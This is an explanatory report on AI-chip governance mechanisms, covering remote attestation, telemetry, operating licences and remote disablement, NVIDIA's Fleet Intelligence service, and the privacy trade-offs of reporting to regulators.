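# Proving compliance or switching off: attestation, privacy and remote disablement in AI chips

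## What is the difference between a chip that proves something and a chip that can be switched off?

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed to train and run AI models, which mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers. The best-known kind is the data-center GPU (graphics processing unit), developed from the chips that draw images in video games. Developers connect thousands of GPUs to train a large model, and operators use more of them to answer users' requests.

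Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most capable AI chips to China, and other governments have also come to see these chips as a way to control AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual reasons. Anyone with the file can copy a dataset, an algorithm or a trained model, whereas a chip is a physical object that a seller can refuse to deliver and an inspector can count. Large clusters also draw enough power to be hard to hide.

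There are many AI chips, but few enough to count. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that by the end of 2025 chip companies had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s (the H100 was NVIDIA's most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024). It also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity. Manufacturing is even more concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the leading American chip designers depend on one Taiwanese company, TSMC, to make the processing wafers and package them with memory, and only three firms supply the memory.

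An export rule mostly works at the moment of sale. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. Officials had no reliable way of knowing who held a chip once it had left the country. Hardware-enabled mechanisms are an attempt to address this problem. The term covers any feature of a chip, or of its firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs the device), that serves a security or governance purpose.

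### The parties and what they fear

The regulator fears smuggled chips and large undeclared training runs. It also has to worry about false evidence, because the people it checks own the machines.

NVIDIA, the largest AI chip designer, fears losing customers over kill switches. It rejected them outright in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, arguing that they would help hackers and "fracture trust in U.S. technology".

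Data center owners and operators have paid for hardware that earns money only while it runs, so an outage is costly whoever causes it. Cloud companies also keep the location and capacity of their sites largely secret, and Sastry and colleagues warn that any new channel for disclosure creates another place where information can leak. Cloud tenants, the customers who rent the chips, keep their models and data on someone else's machines and want assurance that the provider is not copying them. If a regulator starts monitoring those machines, tenants have to worry about the regulator as well as the provider.

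Foreign governments that buy the chips fear depending on whoever controls them. According to PC Gamer, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA in 2025 to explain whether its H20 chip, made for the Chinese market, contained a back door. NVIDIA denied that it did. The worry is reasonable even without a hidden flaw. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that an openly declared power to disable chips remotely would give leverage to the few states that produce them, and that importing states would resist it for that reason.

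The tenant fears information leaving the building, while the foreign government mainly fears a command coming in. A design can fully address one fear and do nothing about the other, so it helps to consider the mechanisms separately.

### Reporting, proving and acting

A mechanism can report data about a chip, prove a claim about it, or act on it. Ansari sorts 20 proposed mechanisms into much the same categories, called monitoring, verification and enforcement. All three can exist in the same building without depending on one another.

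Take an imaginary data center with 5,000 NVIDIA GPUs, whose operator rents them to a company that is training a language model.

Suppose first that the site has a telemetry feed, a stream of data about how its machines are operating. NVIDIA offers such a service, Fleet Intelligence, in which the operator installs a small program on each machine and views the results on a dashboard. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what the program collects, including the serial number of every GPU, the machine's public and private network addresses, the time it last started, clock speeds, memory use, and slowdowns from overheating. A regulator with access to this feed would learn a lot about the site, probably including when the tenant's job was running. But the regulator would have to trust the operator, because the program runs on the operator's own machines and the operator could alter the figures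 before they are sent.

A regulator could instead receive a yes-or-no integrity proof. Fleet Intelligence includes a separate check that can provide one, run daily or on demand. The software collects fingerprints of each GPU's firmware and settings, signed with a key on the device, and sends them to an NVIDIA server, which compares them with the expected values and returns pass or fail. This is attestation, a signed statement from a device about its own state that someone elsewhere can check. A regulator who received only the results would know that 5,000 genuine GPUs were running unaltered firmware, but would receive no figures about the tenant's job. Telemetry and attestation can be provided separately. Fleet Intelligence offers both for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations of chips, but only telemetry for Hopper.

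Neither arrangement can stop a GPU. When NVIDIA previewed the service in December 2025, it described the software as read-only and unable to change a GPU's configuration. A remote off command would need an additional mechanism, such as a circuit or firmware routine that halts the chip when an authorized message arrives (or when an expected one doesn't). The command needs no data about the workload, so whoever controls it may not know what job it interrupts. The integrity proof would not protect the operator if the manufacturer had written an off routine into the official firmware. The GPU could pass its check and still be shut down, because the firmware would be exactly what the manufacturer intended.

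A regulator could combine attestation with remote disablement, for instance by shutting down any chip that fails its check. But how to respond to a failed check is a separate decision, and the check works just as well if the only consequence is a letter or a visit from an inspector. The literature does not always separate verification from enforcement. Ansari classes "remote attestation via cryptographic licensing" as verification, although the chip described slows down or halts when its licence expires, which would ordinarily count as enforcement.

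### Hashes, signatures and keys

The fingerprint in the example is a hash. A hash function computes a short string from a file of any length, 256 bits long in one common standard. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Someone who knows the hash of the genuine firmware can therefore check a chip's firmware by comparing two short strings. Engineers use the term "measurement" for the hash that the chip records and "reference value" for the one that the manufacturer publishes for comparison.

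It isn't feasible to recover a file from its hash if the hash function is good, but anyone can hash a guess and see whether it matches. The purpose of hashing firmware is to allow this check, since the verifier knows which firmware should be there. The hash of a private dataset reveals very little to an outsider, unless they already have a copy of the dataset to try.

A hash alone does not show which device it came from, and a dishonest operator could simply send the right string. Digital signatures deal with this. The signer holds two linked numbers, a private key *sk* that it keeps secret and a public key *pk* that anyone may have. For a message *m*, the signer computes

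*s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*),

and anyone else can run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which succeeds only if someone used *sk* to make the signature and nobody has changed *m* since. Working out *sk* from *pk* would take an impractical amount of computing. In an AI chip the private key sits inside the hardware, and the manufacturer signs the matching public key with a key of its own, which produces a certificate that the key belongs to a real device. This secret key and the circuitry around it form the chip's root of trust, on which every later security claim depends.

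A valid signature shows where a statement came from, but the statement may still be false. A compromised chip can sign a false measurement, and a thief who extracts the key can sign anything.

An off switch can use the same mathematics as attestation, with the roles reversed. In attestation, the chip signs and an outsider checks the signature. With a remote command or an operating licence (a signed, expiring permission without which a chip stops or slows down), the outsider signs and the chip checks the signature, using a public key that the manufacturer built in. So the presence of keys and signatures on a chip does not show whether anyone can turn it off.

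### What a regulator might want proved

The properties below are listed roughly from easiest to hardest. The last column draws on Ansari's April 2026 ratings, which use a four-step scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, and speculative.

| Property | Example of a claim | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine, unaltered device | "This is a real GPU of this model, with official firmware." | Near-term for attestation that builds on commercial features; R&D for versions that withstand a state with physical access |
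| Location | "This chip is not in China." | Near-term in software; R&D for tamper-resistant hardware |
| Amount of computing | "This training run stayed below the legal threshold." | R&D |
| Kind of workload | "This job ran the required safety test", or "it did not train on that dataset." | R&D |

NVIDIA already offers a product that checks whether a device is genuine, so "near-term" is if anything too cautious for that check when the operator cooperates. Location gets the most political attention of the properties to be proved. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way to track a chip's location, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The usual technique times a chip's signed replies to servers at known places and needs no information about what the chip is computing.

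The amount of computing is hard to verify, even though the H100 already has counters for its arithmetic operations. Their designers meant them for debugging, and Ansari notes that they are accessible through firmware interfaces, which makes them weak evidence against an owner who wants to cheat. A training run also spreads over thousands of chips, so the verifier has to add up many counts without missing any or counting work twice.

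Ansari gives proof of the kind of workload the same rating as proof of the amount, but it probably still belongs last. An amount is a single number, while a claim about a safety test or a dataset concerns the content of the job, which the tenant most wants to keep private. An easier substitute is to classify workloads using only outward signs such as power draw and network traffic. Such classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, and Ansari rates them as deployable now in cooperative clouds. But they give only an observer's informed guess, and nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the general argument for checking from inside the chip, which is that outside checks have to infer what the chip is doing, and this leaves room for error and evasion. It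 also describes the hardware security problems of on-chip checks as severe and unsolved.

Properties that are harder to prove depend on easier ones. A signed count of operations can't be trusted if it comes from a chip with doctored firmware, so every later proof starts with proof that the device is genuine.

### The 2024 proposal and its licence

In 1993 the US National Security Agency introduced the Clipper chip, which encrypted communications but left the government a way to read them. Researchers found serious flaws in it. NVIDIA now cites the episode as a reason to reject built-in controls altogether, while CNAS, on the other side of the argument, cites it as an example of a design to avoid.

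Export controls revived interest in such chips. When the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules in October 2023, it asked for proposals for hardware that could limit the training of dangerous models and so qualify for an exemption. In *Secure, Governable Chips*, published by CNAS in January 2024, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers argued that on-chip governance requires neither secret monitoring of users nor back doors. They proposed two mechanisms. Under "verification", a chip's user would make a claim that another party could check, such as how much computing a training run used, without handing over sensitive data. Under "operating licenses", the chip would need a key that the manufacturer or a regulator renewed periodically. The licenses were meant for cases such as an owner who had obtained the chip in breach of an export agreement or refused a legally required check.

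Much of their case for feasibility rested on existing products. Apple uses on-chip mechanisms to keep unauthorized apps off iPhones, and Google uses them to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. These examples show that the mechanisms exist, but they are weaker evidence that the mechanisms would withstand a hostile, well-funded owner with physical access to the chip. The authors acknowledged that companies do not typically design the commercial versions to resist such an attacker. They estimated that adequate protection would take leading firms between 18 months and four years of work.

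The promise of no back doors is easy to accept for the verification half of the proposal, but harder to accept for the licence. A licence that the buyer knows about is not a *secret* way in, so the claim holds as worded. But if a chip stops when an outsider declines to renew its key, that outsider can stop the chip after a delay. The follow-up paper from CNAS in December 2024 tried to soften this by suggesting that issuing a licence might require the agreement of several governments and companies, and said it was not advocating a power to shut chips down remotely at will. The delay matters in practice because an operator with a valid licence can finish a job or plan around its expiry, but it seems less likely to reassure a foreign ministry worried about next year's supply of licences.

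By June 2025, some designers were treating proof as the base function and enforcement as an extra. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposed sealing a second processor in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip. This processor would support verifiable claims about the chip's use, and its firmware could "optionally" enforce rules on that use as well. In such a design, whether the chip only proves things or can also be stopped by someone else depends on which firmware is installed and who is allowed to replace it.

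## How does an AI chip prove that its firmware has not been altered?

A regulator would want to establish first which firmware the chip is running, because every other proof depends on it. Through attestation, the chip itself reports its firmware in a form that the operator can withhold but can't forge. Asking the operator instead would achieve little, because a dishonest operator would give the same answer as an honest one.

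*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, January 2023) defines a common vocabulary for the procedure. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, issued it as an informational document, so it prescribes no message format and nobody is required to follow it. The device that has to prove something is called the attester, and it sends evidence. A verifier checks the evidence and issues a result, and a relying party decides how to act on that result. The manufacturer usually fills two more roles. As endorser, it vouches that the device can measure and sign properly, and as reference value provider, it supplies the measurements that an unaltered device should give. One organization can hold several of these roles.

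Take one GPU in the 5,000-GPU data center from the earlier example, and suppose for now that the regulator does its own checking, as both verifier and relying party.

### Keys and measured boot

The procedure starts in the factory, where each chip gets its key pair and certificate. The manufacturer can generate the pair on factory equipment and copy the private key into the chip, but someone could steal the key while it is outside the chip. If the chip generates the pair itself, the private key never has to leave it. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the factory must still protect the public key on its way to certification. An attacker who substituted their own public key would get a valid certificate for a fake device.

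Either way, the hardware has to keep the private key from the chip's owner as well as from thieves.

A chip doesn't load all its software at once when it starts up. A small program loads a larger one, which loads the next. Call three such stages A, B and C, where A sits in read-only memory that nobody can rewrite, B is a loader and C is the main firmware. Before A starts B, it computes the hash

*m*₁ = H(B)

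and keeps it where B can't change it. B then computes *m*₂ = H(C) before it starts C.

This works because each stage records the next stage's hash before that stage runs. If an attacker alters only C, the genuine B records a hash that differs from the manufacturer's. The attacker could also alter B so that it records the expected hash for C regardless of what it loads, but A records the hash of the altered B before B runs. Hiding a change at one stage therefore always requires changing an earlier stage, back to A. Nothing measures A, so the verifier has to accept it on the manufacturer's endorsement, as part of the root of trust.

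A chip that has only measured boot records a hash of altered firmware but still starts it. Secure boot is a separate feature that blocks firmware without a valid signature from the manufacturer. A chip can have both, and an attestation report can include whether secure boot was on.

### The nonce and the signed evidence

The regulator now picks an unpredictable random number *n*, called a nonce, and sends it to the machine. The GPU gathers its measurements *M* = (*m*₁, …, *m*ₖ), signs them together with the nonce, and returns the evidence

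*E* = (*n*, *M*, *s*, *cert*), where *s* = Sign(*sk*, *n* ‖ *M*).

The symbol ‖ means that one string follows the other, and *cert* is the certificate for the GPU's public key *pk*. The regulator then makes four checks:

1. The manufacturer signed *cert* and has not revoked it.
2. Verify(*pk*, *n* ‖ *M*, *s*) succeeds.
3. The nonce in the evidence is the one the regulator just sent.
4. Every measurement matches a reference value for that stage.

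Each part blocks a particular way of cheating.

| Part | What a dishonest operator could do without it |
|---|---|
| Certificate | Make a key pair on a laptop and sign reports for GPUs that don't exist |
| Signature | Type the expected hashes into a file and send it |
| Nonce | Save a good report, alter the firmware, and send the saved report from then on |
| Measurements | Run altered firmware on a genuine GPU, whose signature would still be valid |
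| Reference values | Send the hashes of altered firmware to a regulator who has nothing to compare them with |

The chip must sign the nonce together with the measurements. If the nonce were sent unsigned alongside the report, the operator could attach a new nonce to old measurements. The nonce must also be hard to guess, or the operator could collect signatures on likely nonces before altering the firmware. NVIDIA's *Attest GPU V3* specifies a random string of 64 hexadecimal characters, which allows 2²⁵⁶ possible values, too many for the operator to collect signatures on in advance.

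The nonce only dates the signature, though. A GPU that started up 40 days ago may have recorded its hashes then and signed them just now. Birkholz and colleagues give a way to bound the age of a measurement:

age ≤ (*t*_verdict − *t*_nonce) + (*t*_signing − *t*_measuring).

The verifier measures the time from nonce to verdict on its own clock, and the chip measures the hash's age on its own, so the two clocks don't have to agree. If the chip reports that a hash is 40 days old and the verdict comes two seconds after the nonce, the hash is at most 40 days and two seconds old at the verdict. The verifier has to trust the chip to report the hash's age correctly. Old hashes are harmless if the firmware can't change without a restart, but they wouldn't reveal that an attacker had used a bug to alter the code in memory after startup.

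A chip could also show that its evidence is recent by signing the time, but it would need a clock that the operator can't set, and many protected environments rely on a clock outside them. Alternatively, a central server could broadcast a new value to every device at intervals, so the verifier wouldn't have to track thousands of nonces. But anyone who can delay those broadcasts can make old evidence look new. An operator under inspection controls the data center's network, so individual nonces seem the safer choice for a regulator.

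### From evidence to verdict

In the comparison with reference values, a verifier might accept any hash from a list of approved firmware versions, or any setting within a range, rather than require one exact string. Birkholz and colleagues call these rules an appraisal policy. The relying party has a separate policy for acting on the result, and might give a failing device less access, take it out of service or send it for repair.

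A regulator that leaves the checking to a separate verifier can receive the result in two ways. In the "passport" model, the operator sends the evidence to the verifier, gets a signed result back and shows it to anyone who asks. In the "background-check" model, the operator gives the evidence to the regulator, who sends it to the verifier and receives the result. The passport model is less work for the regulator, and one result can serve several customers and governments. But the operator may present the result long after receiving it, so the regulator needs to check its date as well as its signature.

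### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence, which NVIDIA made generally available in May 2026, is a commercial service that uses this procedure. The GPU is the attester. NVIDIA is the endorser, the reference value provider and, through its Remote Attestation Service, the verifier. The relying parties are the Fleet Intelligence service and the operator who reads its dashboard. The agent, a program on each machine, only carries messages.

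Suppose the 5,000 GPUs are from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. The operator installs the agent with administrator rights and enrolls each machine. NVIDIA's *Usage* explains that enrollment stores several server addresses on the machine, including one for nonces, so these random numbers evidently come from NVIDIA. This matters because nobody else has reason to believe a report if the operator chose its nonce. The underlying command-line tool does let its user supply the nonce, and NVIDIA's *Getting Started* gives an example. An operator who reused that example every time would lose the protection against replay.

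The agent then collects the evidence, by default once every 24 hours. It uses a library called Corelib, which communicates with the GPU's firmware over SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a protocol for authenticating hardware components. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to Corelib, the library retrieves a report with firmware measurements bound to the nonce, along with the certificates needed to check the report. A machine usually contains several GPUs, each of which signs its own report, and a single request to the verifier can include all the reports with their certificates.

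The Remote Attestation Service receives the evidence and looks up the right Reference Integrity Manifest, a file of reference values that NVIDIA also calls "golden" measurements. NVIDIA signs these manifests, which it generates when it builds the vBIOS, the firmware image stored with the GPU. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes another server that shows whether the certificate behind a manifest's signature is still valid. Without that check, an attacker with a stolen signing key could get altered firmware accepted by signing a false manifest.

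NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists separate entries in the full result for the nonce, the hardware model, a unique device identifier, secure boot and debugging status, and whether the versions of the manifests match those on the GPU. NVIDIA signs the result as a token in a standard format so other software can check it. Fleet Intelligence itself receives a pass or a fail.

The operator could alter the telemetry, but changing even one character of an attestation report would invalidate the GPU's signature. The operator can still easily stop the agent from sending anything. NVIDIA's *Configuration* describes a setting that turns attestation off and another that changes its interval, to a minimum of five minutes. These settings suit a product for owners who want to monitor their own GPUs, but a regulator would need another way to make reporting compulsory.

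#### Confidential computing and the Hopper gap

NVIDIA originally built its attestation service for confidential computing (CC), a mode that turns the GPU into a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose code and data the machine's operator is not meant to read or change. In that mode, a customer checks the GPU before sending it anything sensitive. Fleet Intelligence uses the same technology on machines that are not in that mode. *DEB Installation*, NVIDIA's installation guide for the Fleet Intelligence agent, specifies that the agent's attestation "applies to non-CC mode systems". An operator can therefore get an integrity check without turning on confidential computing, but a pass doesn't show that a tenant's data is hidden from the operator.

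Fleet Intelligence's integrity check leaves out Hopper GPUs such as the H100. The reason is more likely Corelib, which NVIDIA designed for Blackwell and tested on it, than the hardware itself. Hopper GPUs can attest in confidential-computing mode, and NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the steps for the two generations as identical. An H100 owner who needs attestation can therefore use confidential computing, with either NVIDIA's verifier or Intel's own attestation service, which supports H100 and B200 GPUs in that mode (Intel, 2026).

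#### Passing the result to a regulator

An operator can also show the results to outsiders. NVIDIA's *Reports* describes inventory reports that NVIDIA signs, and suggests using them for regulatory compliance and audits. Anyone with NVIDIA's public key can check a report with a free tool. This resembles the passport model, except that the report covers a whole fleet. NVIDIA's launch post mentions fleet reports that include each GPU's current integrity status, which a regulator would care about most.

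A valid signature on the report proves that Fleet Intelligence generated the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the list of GPUs is complete. If the operator enrolled only 4,000 of its 5,000 GPUs, the report would omit the other 1,000 and its signature would still be valid. The regulator would have to learn about the missing GPUs from sales records or a visit.

### When a GPU fails the check

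A failed check doesn't necessarily mean that someone has tampered with the chip. Some NVIDIA Hopper GPUs in confidential-computing mode failed attestation because of a repair that NVIDIA had introduced and approved them for. The repair permanently disables a faulty memory channel by programming fuses inside the GPU, so that the rest can keep working. This changed the GPUs' measurements, and older drivers didn't recognize the new values as legitimate.

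Attestation can also fail for more routine reasons. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* suggests trying again after a nonce mismatch and reinstalling the software if a certificate file is missing. For at least one other error, it recommends that the user stop using the device or software and replace it. A pass-or-fail summary doesn't show which error occurred, and anyone who plans to penalize a failure would need to know that. If a chip shut itself down at the first failed check, its owner would sometimes lose the use of it because of the manufacturer's own maintenance.

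### What "untampered" covers

A pass shows only that, at some time after the verifier issued the nonce, a device holding a private key certified by NVIDIA signed a report whose measurements matched NVIDIA's reference values. If the key has stayed secret and the startup measurements worked as designed, the device is a genuine NVIDIA GPU with official firmware and known settings.

NVIDIA promises a "known-good configuration that is untampered with and up to date", but whether it is up to date depends on how NVIDIA manages its manifests. The attestation service checks whether the manifest's version matches the version on the GPU, so an operator who reinstalled an older official release with a known security flaw might still pass unless NVIDIA had withdrawn the manifest for that release.

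Outsiders may also find it hard to tell what a matching hash represents. A developer studying Hopper's attestation asked on NVIDIA's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* (RIM is short for Reference Integrity Manifest). A match shows that the GPU has what NVIDIA expects it to have, but outsiders still have to trust NVIDIA to have kept flaws and unwelcome functions out of its firmware.

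**A chip that passes attestation may still have an unlawful user.** Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that uses attestation to protect its network and wants to admit only the laptops it owns, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. Export controls have the same problem. In the case CNAS described, a smuggler moved 2,400 chips from Malaysia to China. Those chips could all have been genuine and running official firmware, and they would then pass attestation. The unique identifier in the result could help, but only if the regulator has a register of who is supposed to own each GPU. Locating the GPU requires a different kind of check.

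The regulator also has to count how many different GPUs the reports come from. Otherwise an operator could pass every nonce to one GPU with unaltered firmware while the others ran altered firmware. The signatures would all be valid, but each GPU has its own certificate, so the regulator can easily spot 5,000 reports from the same device.

**The workload may be forbidden even if the firmware is unaltered.** Official firmware will run whatever program a customer loads, so the firmware hashes would be the same for a weather simulation and an illegal training run. In principle, the operating system could extend the chain of measurements by measuring each application before starting it. The verifier would then need reference values for the customer's software, which the customer might not want to identify.

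Attestation may not reveal that someone has opened the chip's package, because it measures code and settings. An attacker who attached a probe to a circuit without changing either would leave every hash unchanged. Hopper's memory repair shows that attestation can detect some physical changes, but that repair altered something the GPU measures, which an intruder would try to avoid. An attacker who extracted the private key could sign a flawless report for any GPU, even one that does not exist. Detecting an opened package requires tamper-evident seals and sensors, which are separate from attestation.

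**The GPU may misbehave between checks.** Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that a device's state can change immediately after it produces its evidence. With a fixed daily check, an operator could load altered firmware just afterwards, run it for most of a day and restore the official version in time for the next check. Shorter intervals leave less time for this, but random timing helps more. Suppose checks arrive at random at an average rate of *r* per hour, and the operator runs altered firmware for *d* hours. The chance that no check falls in that period is

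*P* = *e*^(−*rd*).

If a single GPU ran altered firmware for eight hours, random checks averaging one per day would miss it 72% of the time, and checks averaging one per hour would miss it about 0.03% of the time. Large training runs are easier to catch because they need many GPUs at once. If the operator altered the firmware on 100 GPUs for the same eight hours and the regulator checked each one independently, even the daily rate would leave a chance of about *e*^(−33), practically zero, that all 100 escaped a check.

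The operator could respond by disconnecting the altered GPUs from the verifier. A regulator would then get no answers from them, but a broken cable, a machine under repair or an outage at NVIDIA's verification service can have the same result. The regulator would have to decide in advance how many missed checks to accept before sending an inspector.

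## What does such a proof disclose about the chip's owner?

An attestation report contains no model weights, training data or prompts, and nobody could reconstruct them from it. Its firmware hashes can be the same whether the GPU is training a language model or sitting idle. The owner discloses more through the identifiers sent with the hashes, and by sending reports at all.

### Identifiers and addresses

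The detailed results from NVIDIA's verifier identify the GPU by a field called the ueid, or Universal Entity ID, which works much like a serial number. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues), the internet standard for such results, defines this field. The certificate that the GPU sends with its evidence also identifies the GPU.

According to the verifier's privacy notice, NVIDIA collects these certificates and the sender's IP address to run the service and for security, debugging and troubleshooting. It promises to delete the data when it no longer needs them, but sets no time limit. In the terms for its confidential-computing products, NVIDIA (2026) says it also collects service metadata, telemetry from the attestation software, and customer details such as a name and email address. The terms also list the "device unique identity key pair". This is probably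 loose drafting, because a key pair includes the private key, which a verifier doesn't need and should never receive.

These details matter little for a single GPU but more across a fleet. Suppose a cloud company attests 10,000 GPUs a day in January and 14,000 a day in June. Anyone who receives the reports can see that the company has probably acquired 4,000 GPUs, which model they are and roughly when they arrived. The network addresses may show how the company divides them among its sites. If 500 GPUs stop reporting and the same identifiers later appear at another company's address, the first company has probably sold or leased them. A leaked list of firmware versions would also show an attacker which GPUs still have a known flaw.

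*Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS* (Ounsworth, Tschofenig and Lehmann, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, treats this kind of over-disclosure as a separate threat. It describes "coercive uses" of attestation, in which a verifier or relying party extracts information that the other side wouldn't otherwise give. An operator can refuse a customer who asks for too much but can't easily refuse a regulator, so the law or the message format needs to limit what a regulator receives.

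### What Fleet Intelligence sends

Besides handling the daily attestation, the Fleet Intelligence agent by default sends an inventory every hour and telemetry every minute. NVIDIA lists more than 50 telemetry items, including power, temperature, clock speeds, memory use, memory errors, and the traffic and faults on the links between GPUs.

NVIDIA's stated reasons for collecting these figures mostly concern maintenance. For example, rising error counts can reveal failing memory, and link faults can reveal a badly seated cable. But some of the figures also describe the workload. One counter records how often a GPU is using its tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the multiplication in AI. Another covers only their 16-bit arithmetic, which NVIDIA associates with training and inference (running a finished model). A third covers integer arithmetic, which NVIDIA associates with inference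 on models compressed to use less precise numbers. NVIDIA suggests using the energy counter to find which workloads or tenants consume the most power.

NVIDIA says that the service is opt-in and that the agent is read-only and "only collects machine telemetry and state data". NVIDIA (2026) has published the agent's source code under an open license, so owners can check what it collects. They can also have it write sample output to a local file before they send anything.

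These assurances are useful but limited. A read-only agent can still observe a job, even though it can't interfere with it. "Machine data" can also reflect what the user is doing, because a machine's power draw depends heavily on what it is running. Outsiders can't tell from the published code what NVIDIA does with the data after receiving it. In its launch announcement, NVIDIA said it would continuously gather "anonymous signals" about faults across all installations to help predict failures.

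An owner can provide the proof without sending the telemetry. NVIDIA's configuration guide lists separate settings for metrics, events, machine information, health checks, inventory and attestation. All are on by default, but an owner could turn off everything except attestation. A law that required operators to run the agent would therefore need to specify whether they must send only a daily integrity check or also a minute-by-minute record of their machines.

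### 10,000 chips, two kinds of report

A regulator that already has a list of an operator's 10,000 chips could receive one pass-or-fail result per chip each day, or every chip's utilization and power draw each minute.

| What the regulator could learn | Daily pass or fail | Utilization and power every minute |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the chips run official firmware | Yes | No |
| When a large job starts, pauses and ends | No | Yes, to within a minute or so |
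| How many chips the job uses | No | Usually |
| How much computing it uses | No | Roughly |
| Whether it is training or inference | No | Often, from the pattern over several days |
| Weights, training data or prompts | No | No |

The daily answers contain very little information. If each chip independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the average information in a day's answers is

10,000 × *H*(0.001) ≈ 114 bits, where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

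That is about as much as 14 characters of uncompressed text, and all of it concerns which chips failed.

The minute-by-minute stream contains 2 × 1,440 × 10,000 = 28.8 million readings a day. Suppose they show 6,000 chips going from near idle to almost full power in the same minute and staying there for 60 days, apart from short dips that all 6,000 share. Chips that answer users' questions would usually be busier at some times of day than others, so this is very likely a single training run. The regulator could estimate the amount of computing as

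*C* = *N* × *T* × *F* × *u*,

where *N* is the number of chips, *T* the time in seconds, *F* each chip's maximum number of operations per second and *u* the fraction of that maximum the job achieves. If *F* is 10¹⁵, about right for an H100, and *u* is 0.4, then *C* is about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The value of *u* is a guess, but any value from 0.3 to 0.5 would change the answer by at most a quarter. For comparison, a US executive order in force until January 2025 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations.

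A regulator might want this estimate. A competitor would want it too, along with the date the run ended, which would help it guess when a new model will come out.

More frequent power readings can reveal a training run. In each step of training, the chips compute and then exchange results, so their power draw rises and falls about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in simulated readings of a whole data center's power. When the operator didn't try to hide the training, they detected at least 96% of runs with a 1% false-alarm rate, but the meter had to take at least two readings a second. Fleet Intelligence's default readings, taken a minute apart, would miss the rhythm because they can't show any cycle shorter than two minutes.

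Fleet Intelligence's settings allow intervals as short as one second. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine standard GPU counters once a second and told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Fleet Intelligence collects the same nine quantities. An operator who shortened the interval to diagnose a fault would probably send enough data for someone to classify the tenants' jobs.

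Power readings can also give clues about the model. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* describes a program trained only on power traces recorded while Llama-family models were being trained. It classified the training of Qwen, a different family of language models, as similar, and distinguished it from inference and from the training of an image model. *Energon* (2025) found that language models running on a data-center GPU had power traces that differed with their number of layers and attention heads (components that relate the words in a text to one another). The number of layers reveals far less about a model than its weights would, but companies often keep such details secret.

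Refusing telemetry doesn't fully protect an owner, because someone with access to the wiring can measure the chip's power draw directly. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports an experiment in which a probe measured a single H200's power draw ten million times a second. From five-second recordings, the researchers distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

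### Moving the verifier

An owner who doesn't want NVIDIA to see every report can run a verifier locally. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes a setup in which the owner's machine compares the measurements itself but still contacts NVIDIA for reference values and certificate status. NVIDIA doesn't need to receive the evidence, but it can still see requests from the owner's address, and their timing and content may show which firmware the owner is checking.

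Owners can avoid most of these requests by keeping copies of the reference and certificate data on their own premises. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a product for this, Trust Outpost, for sites with no outside network connection or with strict rules on where data may go. It requires an agreement with NVIDIA, and the copies can become outdated, so a local verifier might keep accepting firmware or a certificate that NVIDIA has withdrawn. Under NVIDIA's terms, companies that store its results and pass them on to customers must publish how often they refresh them and warn that NVIDIA may update its own more often.

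A more basic problem with a local verifier is that a regulator has no reason to believe a result from software the operator controls. The operator could run the verifier in a trusted execution environment and attest the verifier as well. The regulator would then need reference values for the verifier's software and would have to trust the processor running it.

A neutral third party could do the checking instead, but it may need NVIDIA's help. One of Intel's options for GPU attestation forwards the evidence to NVIDIA's service and copies the answer into a result that Intel signs, so NVIDIA still receives the evidence. A third party that did its own comparisons could keep the evidence from NVIDIA, but it would hold the sensitive records itself.

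### Giving the regulator a shorter answer

The regulator often needs much less information than the verifier. NVIDIA's verifier returns an overall result and more detailed results for each device, so an operator could pass on only the overall pass or fail, leaving out firmware versions and identifiers. But a fail without details doesn't distinguish an attack from a missing file, and if nothing in the results identifies a chip, 10,000 passes could all have come from the same chip.

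A fleet total, such as "9,990 of 10,000 chips passed", also hides which chips failed. Someone still has to see the individual results to add them up, and the regulator has to trust that person's count. Repeated totals can leak details. If Monday's total covers 10,000 chips and Tuesday's covers 10,512, the operator has added 512. If two totals cover the same chips except for one, the difference between them reveals that chip's result. A statement that at least 99% of the fleet passed would leak less, but the regulator might not notice a few dozen altered chips.

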